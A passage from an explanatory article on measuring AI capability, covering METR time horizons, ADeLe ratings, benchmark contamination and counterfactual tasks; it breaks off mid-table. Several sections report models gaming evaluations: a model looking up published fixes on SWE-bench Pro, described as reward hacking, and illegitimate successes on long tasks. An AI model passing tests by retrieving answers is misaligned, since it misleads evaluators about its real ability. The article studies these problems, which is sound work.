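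$$\log \frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t,$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. The 50% horizon is the point where the right-hand side is zero, $t = 2^{\alpha/\beta}$. With $\alpha = 3.5$ and $\beta = 0.5$, it is $2^7 = 128$ minutes. For the same model, the curve reaches 80% at only about 19 minutes.

Measured horizons have grown very fast, from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do most of the tasks, and the human completion times for the few long ones were more often guessed. In May, METR warned that measurements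 above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), an update with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR also tested models on work that needs judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

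METR attaches several caveats to the horizons themselves:

- Its tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, unlike most jobs, and models do worse on messier tasks.
- It expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.
- A 50% chance of success is often too low to rely on. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes a METR report from May 2026 that put the best public models at about 12 hours for 50% success and about 1.5 hours for 80%.
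- Some successes are not genuine. In the same report, METR judged at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate.

### Whose working time?

The time a task takes depends on what the person already knows. Someone who wrote a program might fix a bug in it in ten minutes, while a newcomer needs two hours, mostly to learn how the program works. METR times newcomers, and recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer. This is fair to a model that is also new to the program. But if the program is open source and was in the model's training data, the model is closer to the author than to the newcomer, and the fix still counts as a two-hour task even though an insider can do it in ten minutes. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which makes it less likely that a model has memorized the solutions, but the code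 and methods that a task builds on can still be familiar.

Errors in human times affect the length of the horizon more than its growth. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that could change the doubling time.

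The choice of tasks can also affect the estimated growth rate. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days (METR, 2026).

Repeated runs show that the time a task takes people only partly predicts whether a model will succeed. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and has mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of all sets of repeated runs were either all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent and had the fitted probabilities. So tasks of the same length can be reliably easy or reliably hard for a given model. Familiarity from training could cause this, but so could a missing skill or a flaw in the task.

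Nguyen and Fithian also questioned whether each doubling means the same amount of progress. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI systems from the results and compared it with human time. Difficulty rose steadily with time except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore a much smaller step than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Human time was still a strong predictor of success across METR's software tasks as a whole, but Nguyen and Fithian cite other researchers who found it a poor predictor for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

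### ADeLe and its rating for atypical items

One response to these problems is to rate tasks on several demands instead of one. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ADeLe (annotated demand levels), a collection of 16,108 items from 63 tasks in public benchmarks. A language model followed written rubrics to rate every item on 18 scales from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, which is high when an item combines many small problems, and atypicality, which runs from common to unique. A separate rating records how hard it is to guess the answer.

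Atypicality is in the set to account for contamination, the presence of test items or close equivalents in a system's training data.

Zhou and colleagues ran 15 language models on the items and gave each model an ability level on every scale. A model with levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail an item that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its level on the second scale is too low. Unlike ability estimates in item response theory, these levels don't depend on which other systems took the test. A model's levels on the knowledge scales depended mostly on its size, while training models to reason at length raised their levels in logic, mathematics and learning, so a single score would mix two kinds of progress.

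They then trained a simple program, called an assessor, to predict from the ratings whether a model would solve a particular item. It predicted better than assessors that used the items' raw text, especially on tasks and benchmarks it had not trained on. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) likewise uses the ratings to estimate, before a model answers, how likely it is to fail.

This is good evidence that the scales carry over to tests that are new to the assessor, but the language models may have been trained on those tests, since the items come from public benchmarks. Atypicality is also a property of the item, so it is the same for every system. If one developer has trained its model on a million machine-made puzzles of a rare kind, a puzzle of that kind can have a high atypicality rating and still be routine for that model. The rating estimates how new an item would be to a typical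 system, which is useful when nobody can inspect the training data.

### Which measure for which decision?

Fixed scales are the better guide when the tasks a model will do resemble the ones it was tested on. A forecaster who wants to know how fast models are improving at software can use METR's trend, and a firm choosing a model can use scores on tasks like its own.

Predictions get worse as the work becomes less like the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met Epoch's standard for employees. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons at 80% success, extrapolated from benchmark scores, with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41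 times as long as Google's.

These gaps are a reason to distrust extrapolation, but they don't show that tests of unfamiliar problems would have predicted better. A model can do badly at a familiar kind of everyday work because the instructions are vague or because it lacks background that colleagues share.

Unfamiliar problems are more informative when nobody can build a representative test, for example when an operator has to decide whether to leave a system unattended in conditions that will change. Success on unfamiliar problems depends less on recall, so it is better evidence that the system will succeed in new conditions. The inference still depends on how varied the test problems are. GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the puzzle games, for instance, poorly predicted its performance in mathematics.

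With ratings like ADeLe's, a tester can rate the same items for both difficulty and atypicality. Suppose a system solves 85% of the common items at a given level of reasoning but only 40% of the atypical ones. A firm that processes ordinary invoices can plan on 85%, but an operator who expects unusual cases should plan on 40%, or less if the developer may have trained the system on similar items.

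## Test questions that leak into training data

Test items can get into a model's training data by several routes, some of which leave very little for a developer to find.

### How a test stops being new

The simplest kind of leak is an exact copy of a test question in the training data. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of 1,000 logic-grid puzzles, and Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of them, word for word, in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and they think the copies probably caused the increase. Olmo 3's developers have since corrected the mistake.

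Training data can also contain the same content as a test item in different words, which researchers call a semantic duplicate. Learning one is enough to solve the other. For example, MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and Olmo 3's pretraining data contains a C-style function written for the same task. That function gives the wrong answer because C rounds 4/3 down to 1, but it still contains the formula.

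When a benchmark consists of real software bugs, the fixes usually become part of the software. Developers train models on recent versions of popular programs, which contain the fixes along with release notes and discussions that explain them. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks. The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training, included over 85% of the programs the bugs came from, and more than half of the fixes were still present in those programs.

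Some developers also deliberately have models rephrase existing problems in bulk. If the originals include a public benchmark, the rephrased problems in effect include it too, whether or not the developer intended this.

A model that can search the web can find test answers online even if they weren't in its training data. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran search agents on six sets of medical questions. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set that many exam-preparation sites reproduce, their main agent opened a page containing both the question and its answer. It answered over 95% of those questions correctly. They estimate that leaks raise whole-benchmark scores by up to 4%, although their comparison assumes that questions with and without leaks are equally hard.

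### What the standard filters miss

Before training, developers compare their data with the benchmarks they plan to report and delete whatever matches. The most common filter is 13-gram overlap, which OpenAI used for GPT-3. It flags any run of 13 consecutive words that a training document shares with a test item. For GPT-4, OpenAI checked for shared strings of 50 characters instead. Both filters catch exact and lightly edited copies, but the first misses a paraphrase that changes every twelfth word. The instruction in the sphere exercise is ten words long, so even an exact copy could not produce a 13-word match by itself.

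Embedding search can find paraphrases and translations. A model converts each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and texts with similar content get similar embeddings. The filter then deletes training items whose embeddings are too close to a test item's. Choosing the cut-off is difficult. In Olmo 3's data, almost no pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, while 60 to 85% of pairs above 0.8 were. A cut-off of 0.8 would therefore delete some harmless text and miss every duplicate with a lower similarity.

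Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on duplicates they had confirmed in Olmo 3's data. The duplicates were of MBPP exercises and of problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates removed | MBPP duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
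| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| Code embeddings, cut-off 0.8 | Not run | 0.20% |
| All tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These percentages probably understate how well the filters work. Olmo 3's developers had already filtered their data, so many of the easily caught duplicates would have been removed before the search began. The table does show that a developer can apply the usual filters in good faith and still leave many semantic duplicates behind.

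### How common semantic duplicates are

To find the duplicates, Spiesberger and colleagues embedded a 1% sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each test problem, they took the closest matches from each of five datasets and had a language model judge whether each was a duplicate. A second model rechecked the positives. They found at least one duplicate for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems and for every MBPP exercise.

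The judge looks at hundreds of pairs per problem and will flag some by mistake, but too few to explain these figures. About 40% of the close matches sampled for MBPP were duplicates, while the judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that people had labelled as non-duplicates. The judge also missed many real duplicates, and 99% of the pretraining data was not searched.

The definition of a duplicate matters more, because in 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems shared only an algorithm. In one MBPP exercise, for example, the task is to find the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a binary string. In its duplicate in the training data, the task is to find the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. These are the same problem if each 0 counts as +1 and each 1 as −1, but it takes some skill to notice this. The 76% is therefore good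 evidence that few contest problems need a method that the training data lacks, but much weaker evidence that the model can recall the answers.

### What training on duplicates does to scores

To test the effect directly, Spiesberger and colleagues then split a benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half (the seen items), and tested it on the original items of both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark as a control. If training on duplicates only helps the model recall particular answers, its score on the unseen half should not improve. If the training makes it better at reasoning in general, its scores should improve on both the unseen half and the control.

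They did this for MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR, a set of murder mysteries in which the model must pick the culprit from two suspects. The table gives accuracy before and after training on semantic duplicates. MuSR and ZebraLogic had several kinds of duplicate, so for each the table shows a kind that gave the best or nearly the best result on the seen half.

| Benchmark | Before | Seen half, after | Unseen half, after | Control, before and after |
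|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3%, 29.8% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |

On MuSR, scores rose as much on the unseen half as on the seen half, by more than 20 points, while the control barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalization, meaning that the model improves on new items from the same benchmark but not on related benchmarks. Training on non-duplicate texts whose embeddings were close to those of the test items gave no comparable gain, so similarity of topic doesn't explain the result. Training on semantic duplicates hardly changed ZebraLogic scores, and one heavily altered kind of duplicate lowered them by more than eight points. Olmo 3 had already trained on copies of about half of ZebraLogic, so it had already seen many of the puzzles counted as unseen.

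The evidence that the gains don't transfer is weak because the controls are poor. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, the control for MuSR, where guessing would score about 24%, so the test is probably too hard to show an improvement. The control for ZebraLogic is ARC-Challenge (unrelated to ARC-AGI), which consists of science questions rather than logic puzzles. HumanEval, the control for MBPP, is the best match of the three because both are sets of programming exercises, and the gains did transfer there, raising the score by almost 12 points.

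A further experiment used a more realistic rate of duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given MBPP exercise, and they trained Olmo 3 and two Qwen models on data with duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, each at that rate. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen mysteries than models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, over half of that gap arose because the clean model got worse between the fifth pass and the tenth. The setup was also somewhat unnatural, because the duplicates together made up 5% of the training examples and the search found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's original data.

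Despite these reservations, the MuSR result is a problem for anyone who relies on a held-out set. A developer could keep half of a benchmark secret, train on paraphrases of the public half, and see the score on the secret half rise by 20 points.

### GSM1k

The most direct way to measure the effect of leaks is to write new questions of the same kind and compare the scores. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) did this for GSM8k, a popular benchmark of school arithmetic problems. The new set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from any language model.

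The comparison is only fair if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, and Zhang and colleagues checked this in several ways. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Two models that predate GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

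The most affected models scored about 8% lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k. Nearly all models in the Phi and Mistral families showed a drop, but the strongest models of the time showed little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8k tended to have larger drops, which points to memorization, though the relationship was loose ($r^2 = 0.36$). Even the models whose scores dropped could do much of the arithmetic. Phi-2's score fell by 6%, but it still solved over half of the new problems.

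The strongest models may have avoided a drop because their developers cleaned the data better, or because the models could solve such problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone.

But a comparison of this kind can't detect shallow generalization. After training on duplicates, Olmo 3 scored 87.5% on the seen mysteries and 87.9% on the unseen ones. Someone who used the unseen mysteries as a fresh test would have found no drop in the score and might have concluded that contamination hadn't raised it.

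### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and it passes if its changes satisfy tests it cannot see. Announcements of new models routinely included scores on the benchmark until OpenAI stopped reporting them in February 2026.

OpenAI gave two reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). First, engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems they audited, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently. Many of the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, or checked for features that the problem description never mentioned. Second, the benchmark was contaminated, which makes these flaws worse because a model that has memorized the original fix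 can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions. One task in the web framework Django required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

To see how widespread the problem was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about the tasks. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and its fix when given only the task's identifier. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI's example for GPT-5.2 is less convincing because the hint in the question nearly reveals the fix. The transcripts are strong evidence that these models had seen some of the tasks, but we can't determine from them how many.

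Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to count leaked test questions. They revealed each issue report to a model piece by piece, without the code, while experts looked for details that the model could not have taken from the prompt. Every model tested showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the fix or details of the tests on more than 18%. The weaker signs include naming the right file, which a model may do just because it knows the project well. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% outside it.

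Wu and colleagues examined how much this familiarity adds to the scores. They counted a task as contaminated if the model had apparently trained on the project and the fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cut-off. This left 174 clean tasks out of 500 for most of the leading entries. On the clean tasks, the top ten entries' scores were lower by 5 to 12% of their original value, and by 20 to 29% on tasks that take a person one to four hours.

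Some of the overall drop comes from the mix of tasks rather than from memory, because these long tasks make up 14% of the clean set but only 8% of the full one. The best entry's score fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, and the change in mix alone would have lowered it to about 76.3%. The larger drop on long tasks is quite uncertain because it is based on at most 25 clean tasks per entry.

Chen and colleagues instead disguised the projects, mainly by renaming files and functions, and scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. The largest drop came from tasks chosen because they showed strong signs of leakage. The same disguise caused no drop on 110 tasks newer than the model, which suggests that the disguise itself doesn't make tasks harder. This is limited evidence, because the model solved only 19 of those tasks with or without the disguise, and a drop in proportion to its earlier one would have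 been only four or five tasks.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Models can also look up the answers. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting. In 63% of its successes, the model had retrieved the fix, usually from the web and sometimes from the project's version history. When Cursor blocked both sources, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the fix.

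This behaviour seems to have grown quickly. In December 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported successful look-ups in at least 0.1% of their logs for SWE-bench Verified. Jain found a gap of less than one point for Claude Opus 4.6 and 20.7 points for Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5.

### Private, dated and generated tests

Test-makers have three main ways of keeping questions new, and each guarantees something different.

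| Remedy | What it guarantees | What can still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | The exact items are not in the training data, as long as nobody leaks them | The type of question and the methods it needs |
| Questions dated after the model's training | The exact items are not in the training data, if the dates are right | Older material that the questions reuse |
| Generated variants | The model has probably not stored the answer to this version | The template behind all the versions |

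A private test set is hard to keep private because testing a commercial model means sending the questions to its developer's computers. Zhang and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on these questions, but kept a few extra problems out of GSM1k in case it leaked. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests that test-makers share solutions only on request, so that the solutions don't end up in training data or search results. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking a test set for errors, which matters because OpenAI found many flaws in public ones.

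Dates are easier for outsiders to check, but a recent question may have old content. When Wu and colleagues tested their detector on projects created after a model's training data was collected, it wrongly flagged some of them as known. In 90% of those cases, the new project had reused older code. Dated sets also have to be replaced with every new model, because its training data may include the old questions. A model that can search the web can look up the published fix for a recent bug, so the tester has to restrict the harness as well. Cursor deleted the version history and blocked every site except those needed to install software.

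Generated variants take little effort to produce, so a tester can use each one only once. Zhang and colleagues object that a generator that changes only the numbers covers a tiny part of the possible problems. Such a variant is also a semantic duplicate of the original, because a model that learns to solve one can solve the other. It can detect a model that has memorized an answer, but a model that has trained on the template will pass.

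None of the three guarantees that a problem is of a new kind for the system. A tester would have to know what kinds of problem the developer has trained on to be sure of that. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting each score alongside the model's score on a control benchmark from the same field. If a model improves on the target benchmark but not on the control, that would suggest shallow generalization, provided the model scores well above chance on the control.

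### Does contamination explain recent progress?

Scores don't collapse on clean questions, as they should if contamination explained all of the recent progress. The best score on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, a gain of 57 points. Preventing look-ups lowered Opus 4.8's score by about 14 points. If memory of the projects accounts for another 14 points, the largest drop that Chen and colleagues measured, about half of the gain would remain. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different models and benchmarks, and the two effects may overlap, but it errs toward overstating the effect of contamination.

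The trend over time also counts against the idea that memory is driving the improvement. Wu and colleagues found that removing contaminated tasks from SWE-bench Verified lowered scores by 42.5% for models from 2023 and by 5.2% for models from 2025. Scores on the clean tasks therefore grew proportionally faster than scores on the whole benchmark. If memory were the driver, we'd expect them to grow more slowly.

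Shallow generalization is harder to rule out. A model trained on every popular type of test question could do well on new questions of those types and much worse on anything else, and removing questions found in the training data would not reveal this. Spiesberger and colleagues say their results show that benchmark gains are partly shallow, but they warn against treating the results as proof that the gains are illusory. Their estimate of 10 to 11 points comes from one benchmark and three small models. No comparable figure exists for the largest closed models, because only their developers can search the training data.

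## Experiments that separate memorization from generalization

New questions of a familiar type can't reveal shallow generalization, so some experimenters alter the task itself. They usually take a task that a model does well and change one detail, so that the new version is much rarer in training data but the procedure for solving it stays the same. The model's score should barely change if it has learned the procedure, but should fall if it relies on stored answers or on habits that work only in the usual case.

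### Counterfactual tasks

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, called these altered versions counterfactual tasks and built them for 11 kinds of problem. The simplest is two-digit addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. To add 35 and 47, a solver first adds 5 and 7 to get twelve. Twelve is one nine and three ones, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 83. The same steps in base 10 give 82. Other tasks used a version of Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and chords on a retuned guitar.

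A model could fail such a task by overlooking the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore added a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the changed rule. For base 9, they asked which number comes next (20 follows 18, for example). GPT-4 usually passed these checks.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM 2 did much worse on the counterfactual versions, though mostly better than chance. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. When GPT-3.5 had to write code that drew objects upside down, the share of valid programs fell from 99% to 62%. Showing GPT-4 worked examples of addition in the unusual bases narrowed the gap, but the improvement levelled off by 16 examples.

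Models that did better on the ordinary tasks generally did better on the counterfactual ones too. Some of their skill therefore carried over, so these results don't mean that the models had only memorized answers. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

A model's accuracy on a variant of a familiar task can depend on how common the variant is or how close it is to the usual task. In arithmetic, bases 9 and 11 are closest to base 10, but all the models tested did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use. For guitar tunings, closeness mattered more. GPT-4's accuracy generally fell as the strings moved further from the standard notes, except in one popular alternative tuning.

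### Ciphers with likely and unlikely answers

Pretraining makes language models favor likely text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) therefore predicted in *Embers of Autoregression* that models would do better when the correct answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

One test used the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 12, "well" becomes "iqxx", which is decoded by counting back 12 places from each letter. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. On a task that only required reversing a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones.

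The size of the shift also mattered. A shift of 13 appears over 100 times more often in internet text than a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. From a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first four words have the right lengths, and one is correct, but the rest is fluent text that has little to do with the cipher.

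GPT-4 showed a similar contrast in arithmetic. It correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When McCoy and colleagues asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no common use, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) applied the design to GSM8K, the benchmark of school arithmetic problems that GSM1k imitates. It turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated many versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on these versions than on the originals, though the strongest models' scores dropped only a little. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names.

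Adding an irrelevant clause lowered scores much more, by up to 65%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, yet some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. A model could pick up this habit from school problems, where nearly every number is needed. But the extra clause also changes the procedure, because the solver has to decide which facts matter. The much smaller drop from changing only names and numbers is therefore the cleaner measure of memorization.

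### Are the altered versions harder for everyone?

A lower score on the altered version isn't evidence of memorization if that version is harder. A person who has always counted in tens would also make mistakes in base 9. Wu and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out a difference in difficulty. Base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of, and sums in base 9 are on average slightly longer than in base 10.

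The paper's own comparison of bases partly answers the objection. The models did better in base 8 than in base 9, although sums in base 8 are even longer. If the length of the sums explained the difficulty, the models should have done worse in base 8.

The cipher experiment has a stronger control, since decoding an unlikely message takes the same steps as decoding a likely one. A person working letter by letter would do equally well on both, though someone who guessed the rest of a word from its first letters would do better on likely messages. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, checked whether shifting itself was too hard for GPT-4. When it had to answer directly, GPT-4 did badly at most shifts of letters, but it was nearly perfect on an equivalent task with numbers. Part of that difference may come from how text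 is split into tokens. A token often covers several letters, so the letter version can require the extra step of splitting words up.

The most direct control is to give both versions to people, as one group did with linguistics puzzles.

### Disguised linguistics problems

A linguistics olympiad problem gives the solver some words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their translations. The solver works out the rules and uses them to translate something else. This requires no prior knowledge of the language, but a model that already knows the language can skip the reasoning. After researchers removed the information needed to solve a Welsh problem, GPT-4o still gave the correct Welsh for "A doctor went to Wales".

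*LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) blocked this shortcut by swapping the letters of the language in 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. The swaps had to preserve the patterns that solvers need to find. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" is -siz, -suz, -süz or -sız, depending on the vowel before it, so a swap that separated paired vowels would hide the rule. Experts wrote separate swapping rules for each problem, and two former medallists checked a sample.

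The best models scored about 59% on the original problems, but none scored above 48% on the disguised ones. GPT-5 had the top score. As a control, 172 people each tried either the original or the disguised version of one of six fairly easy problems. People did 5.7% worse on the disguised versions. On the same six problems, the drop was 8.6% for all models on average but only 5.8% for reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. The disguise may therefore have lowered reasoning models' scores on these six problems only by making the text awkward to read.

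The harder problems have no human comparison, but the pattern across languages suggests that knowledge of the language matters there. Drops were especially large for widely spoken languages, at 59 percentage points for the Japanese and Finnish problems and 57 for the Italian one. If the disguise only made text awkward, we would have little reason to expect more harm in languages that models know well. Khouja and colleagues also found a comparable drop on five problems that the olympiad had not yet put online, where the models can't have been recalling published answers. They were probably using what they knew of the languages.

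In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, a test from August 2026, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) gave models new problems in obscure languages from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad. Members of the official jury graded five sets of answers. Claude Opus 4.8 received 79.5 points, which would have placed it fourth among the human contestants; the lowest gold-medal score was 70.0.

Sánchez and colleagues removed the languages' names and background from the problems to estimate how much the model relied on prior knowledge. Claude Opus 4.8's automatic score fell by 3.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 15.2 to a gain of 10.0, so a fairly large effect remains possible. Of the five languages, only Yélî Dnye showed a clear drop across models (5.8 points).

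This is a weaker disguise than swapping letters, because a model may still recognize the words. When asked to pick real words of these languages from four options, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 52.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 75%, where guessing would give 25%. Still, large web collections contain less than a megabyte of text labelled as Yup'ik, the best represented of the five, which is very little to learn a language from. The medal-level score is good evidence that a current model can work out rules it has hardly seen. However, the type of puzzle was familiar, since the olympiads publish their past problems.

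### Rare programming languages

Programming allows a larger change, because researchers can ask for the same program in a language that hardly anyone uses. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 problems in five "esoteric" languages, which were designed to be strange. Brainfuck has eight commands that operate on a row of memory cells. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks count, and a program in Shakespeare reads like a play. The code-sharing site GitHub lists about 685,000 projects under Python, 2,028 under Brainfuck and 11 under Shakespeare.

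The best models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the esoteric languages, with full documentation in the prompt, the best result was 11.2%, which GPT-5.4 reached in Befunge-98 with up to five rounds of feedback from running its code. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025), in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth, a language derived from Python. Examples seem to help more when they connect the new language to a familiar one.

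Three months later, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave models a harness that let them edit files, keep their work from problem to problem and run code any number of times. The researchers dropped one of the five languages because its programs ran too slowly. In the other four, GPT-5.4 now solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%.

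Both models often wrote and debugged Python programs that generated the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, instead of writing those languages directly. On one Brainfuck problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters directly and failed. It then wrote a generator, which produced 24,500 characters of Brainfuck that passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues forbade generators, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 79 of 80 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's fell from 64 to 27.

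Weaker models did not gain much from advice. Given a written description of the strategy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of 80 Brainfuck problems. With a small library of Python functions for building generators, it solved 64. The same library raised GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53 but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use the method but not build its parts, and Haiku could do neither.

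Rarity alone can't explain the scores. Whitespace has about one-sixteenth as many GitHub projects as Brainfuck, but GPT-5.4 mini solved 88.8% of the Whitespace problems and 6.3% of the Brainfuck ones. Brainfuck programmers have to keep track of every memory cell, which is hard for people too. Neither study had a human control group, so we can't tell how much of the drop from 100% in Python comes from unfamiliarity and how much from difficulty.

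### Has the gap closed?

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated the cipher experiment on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. o1 was far more accurate than GPT-4, but its accuracy still ranged from 92% for the most likely answers to 47% for the least likely.

A test that is easy for a model can hide its dependence on familiar material. For example, o1 formed acronyms from the second letters of words, a rare variant of a common task, almost as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% and 100%), but it used far more tokens for the second letters. In harder versions of other tasks, a gap in accuracy between common and rare variants reappeared. When the words to be sorted all began with the letter *i*, o1 was worse at putting them in reverse alphabetical order than in alphabetical order.

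| Comparison | System | Familiar version | Less familiar version |
|---|---|---|---|
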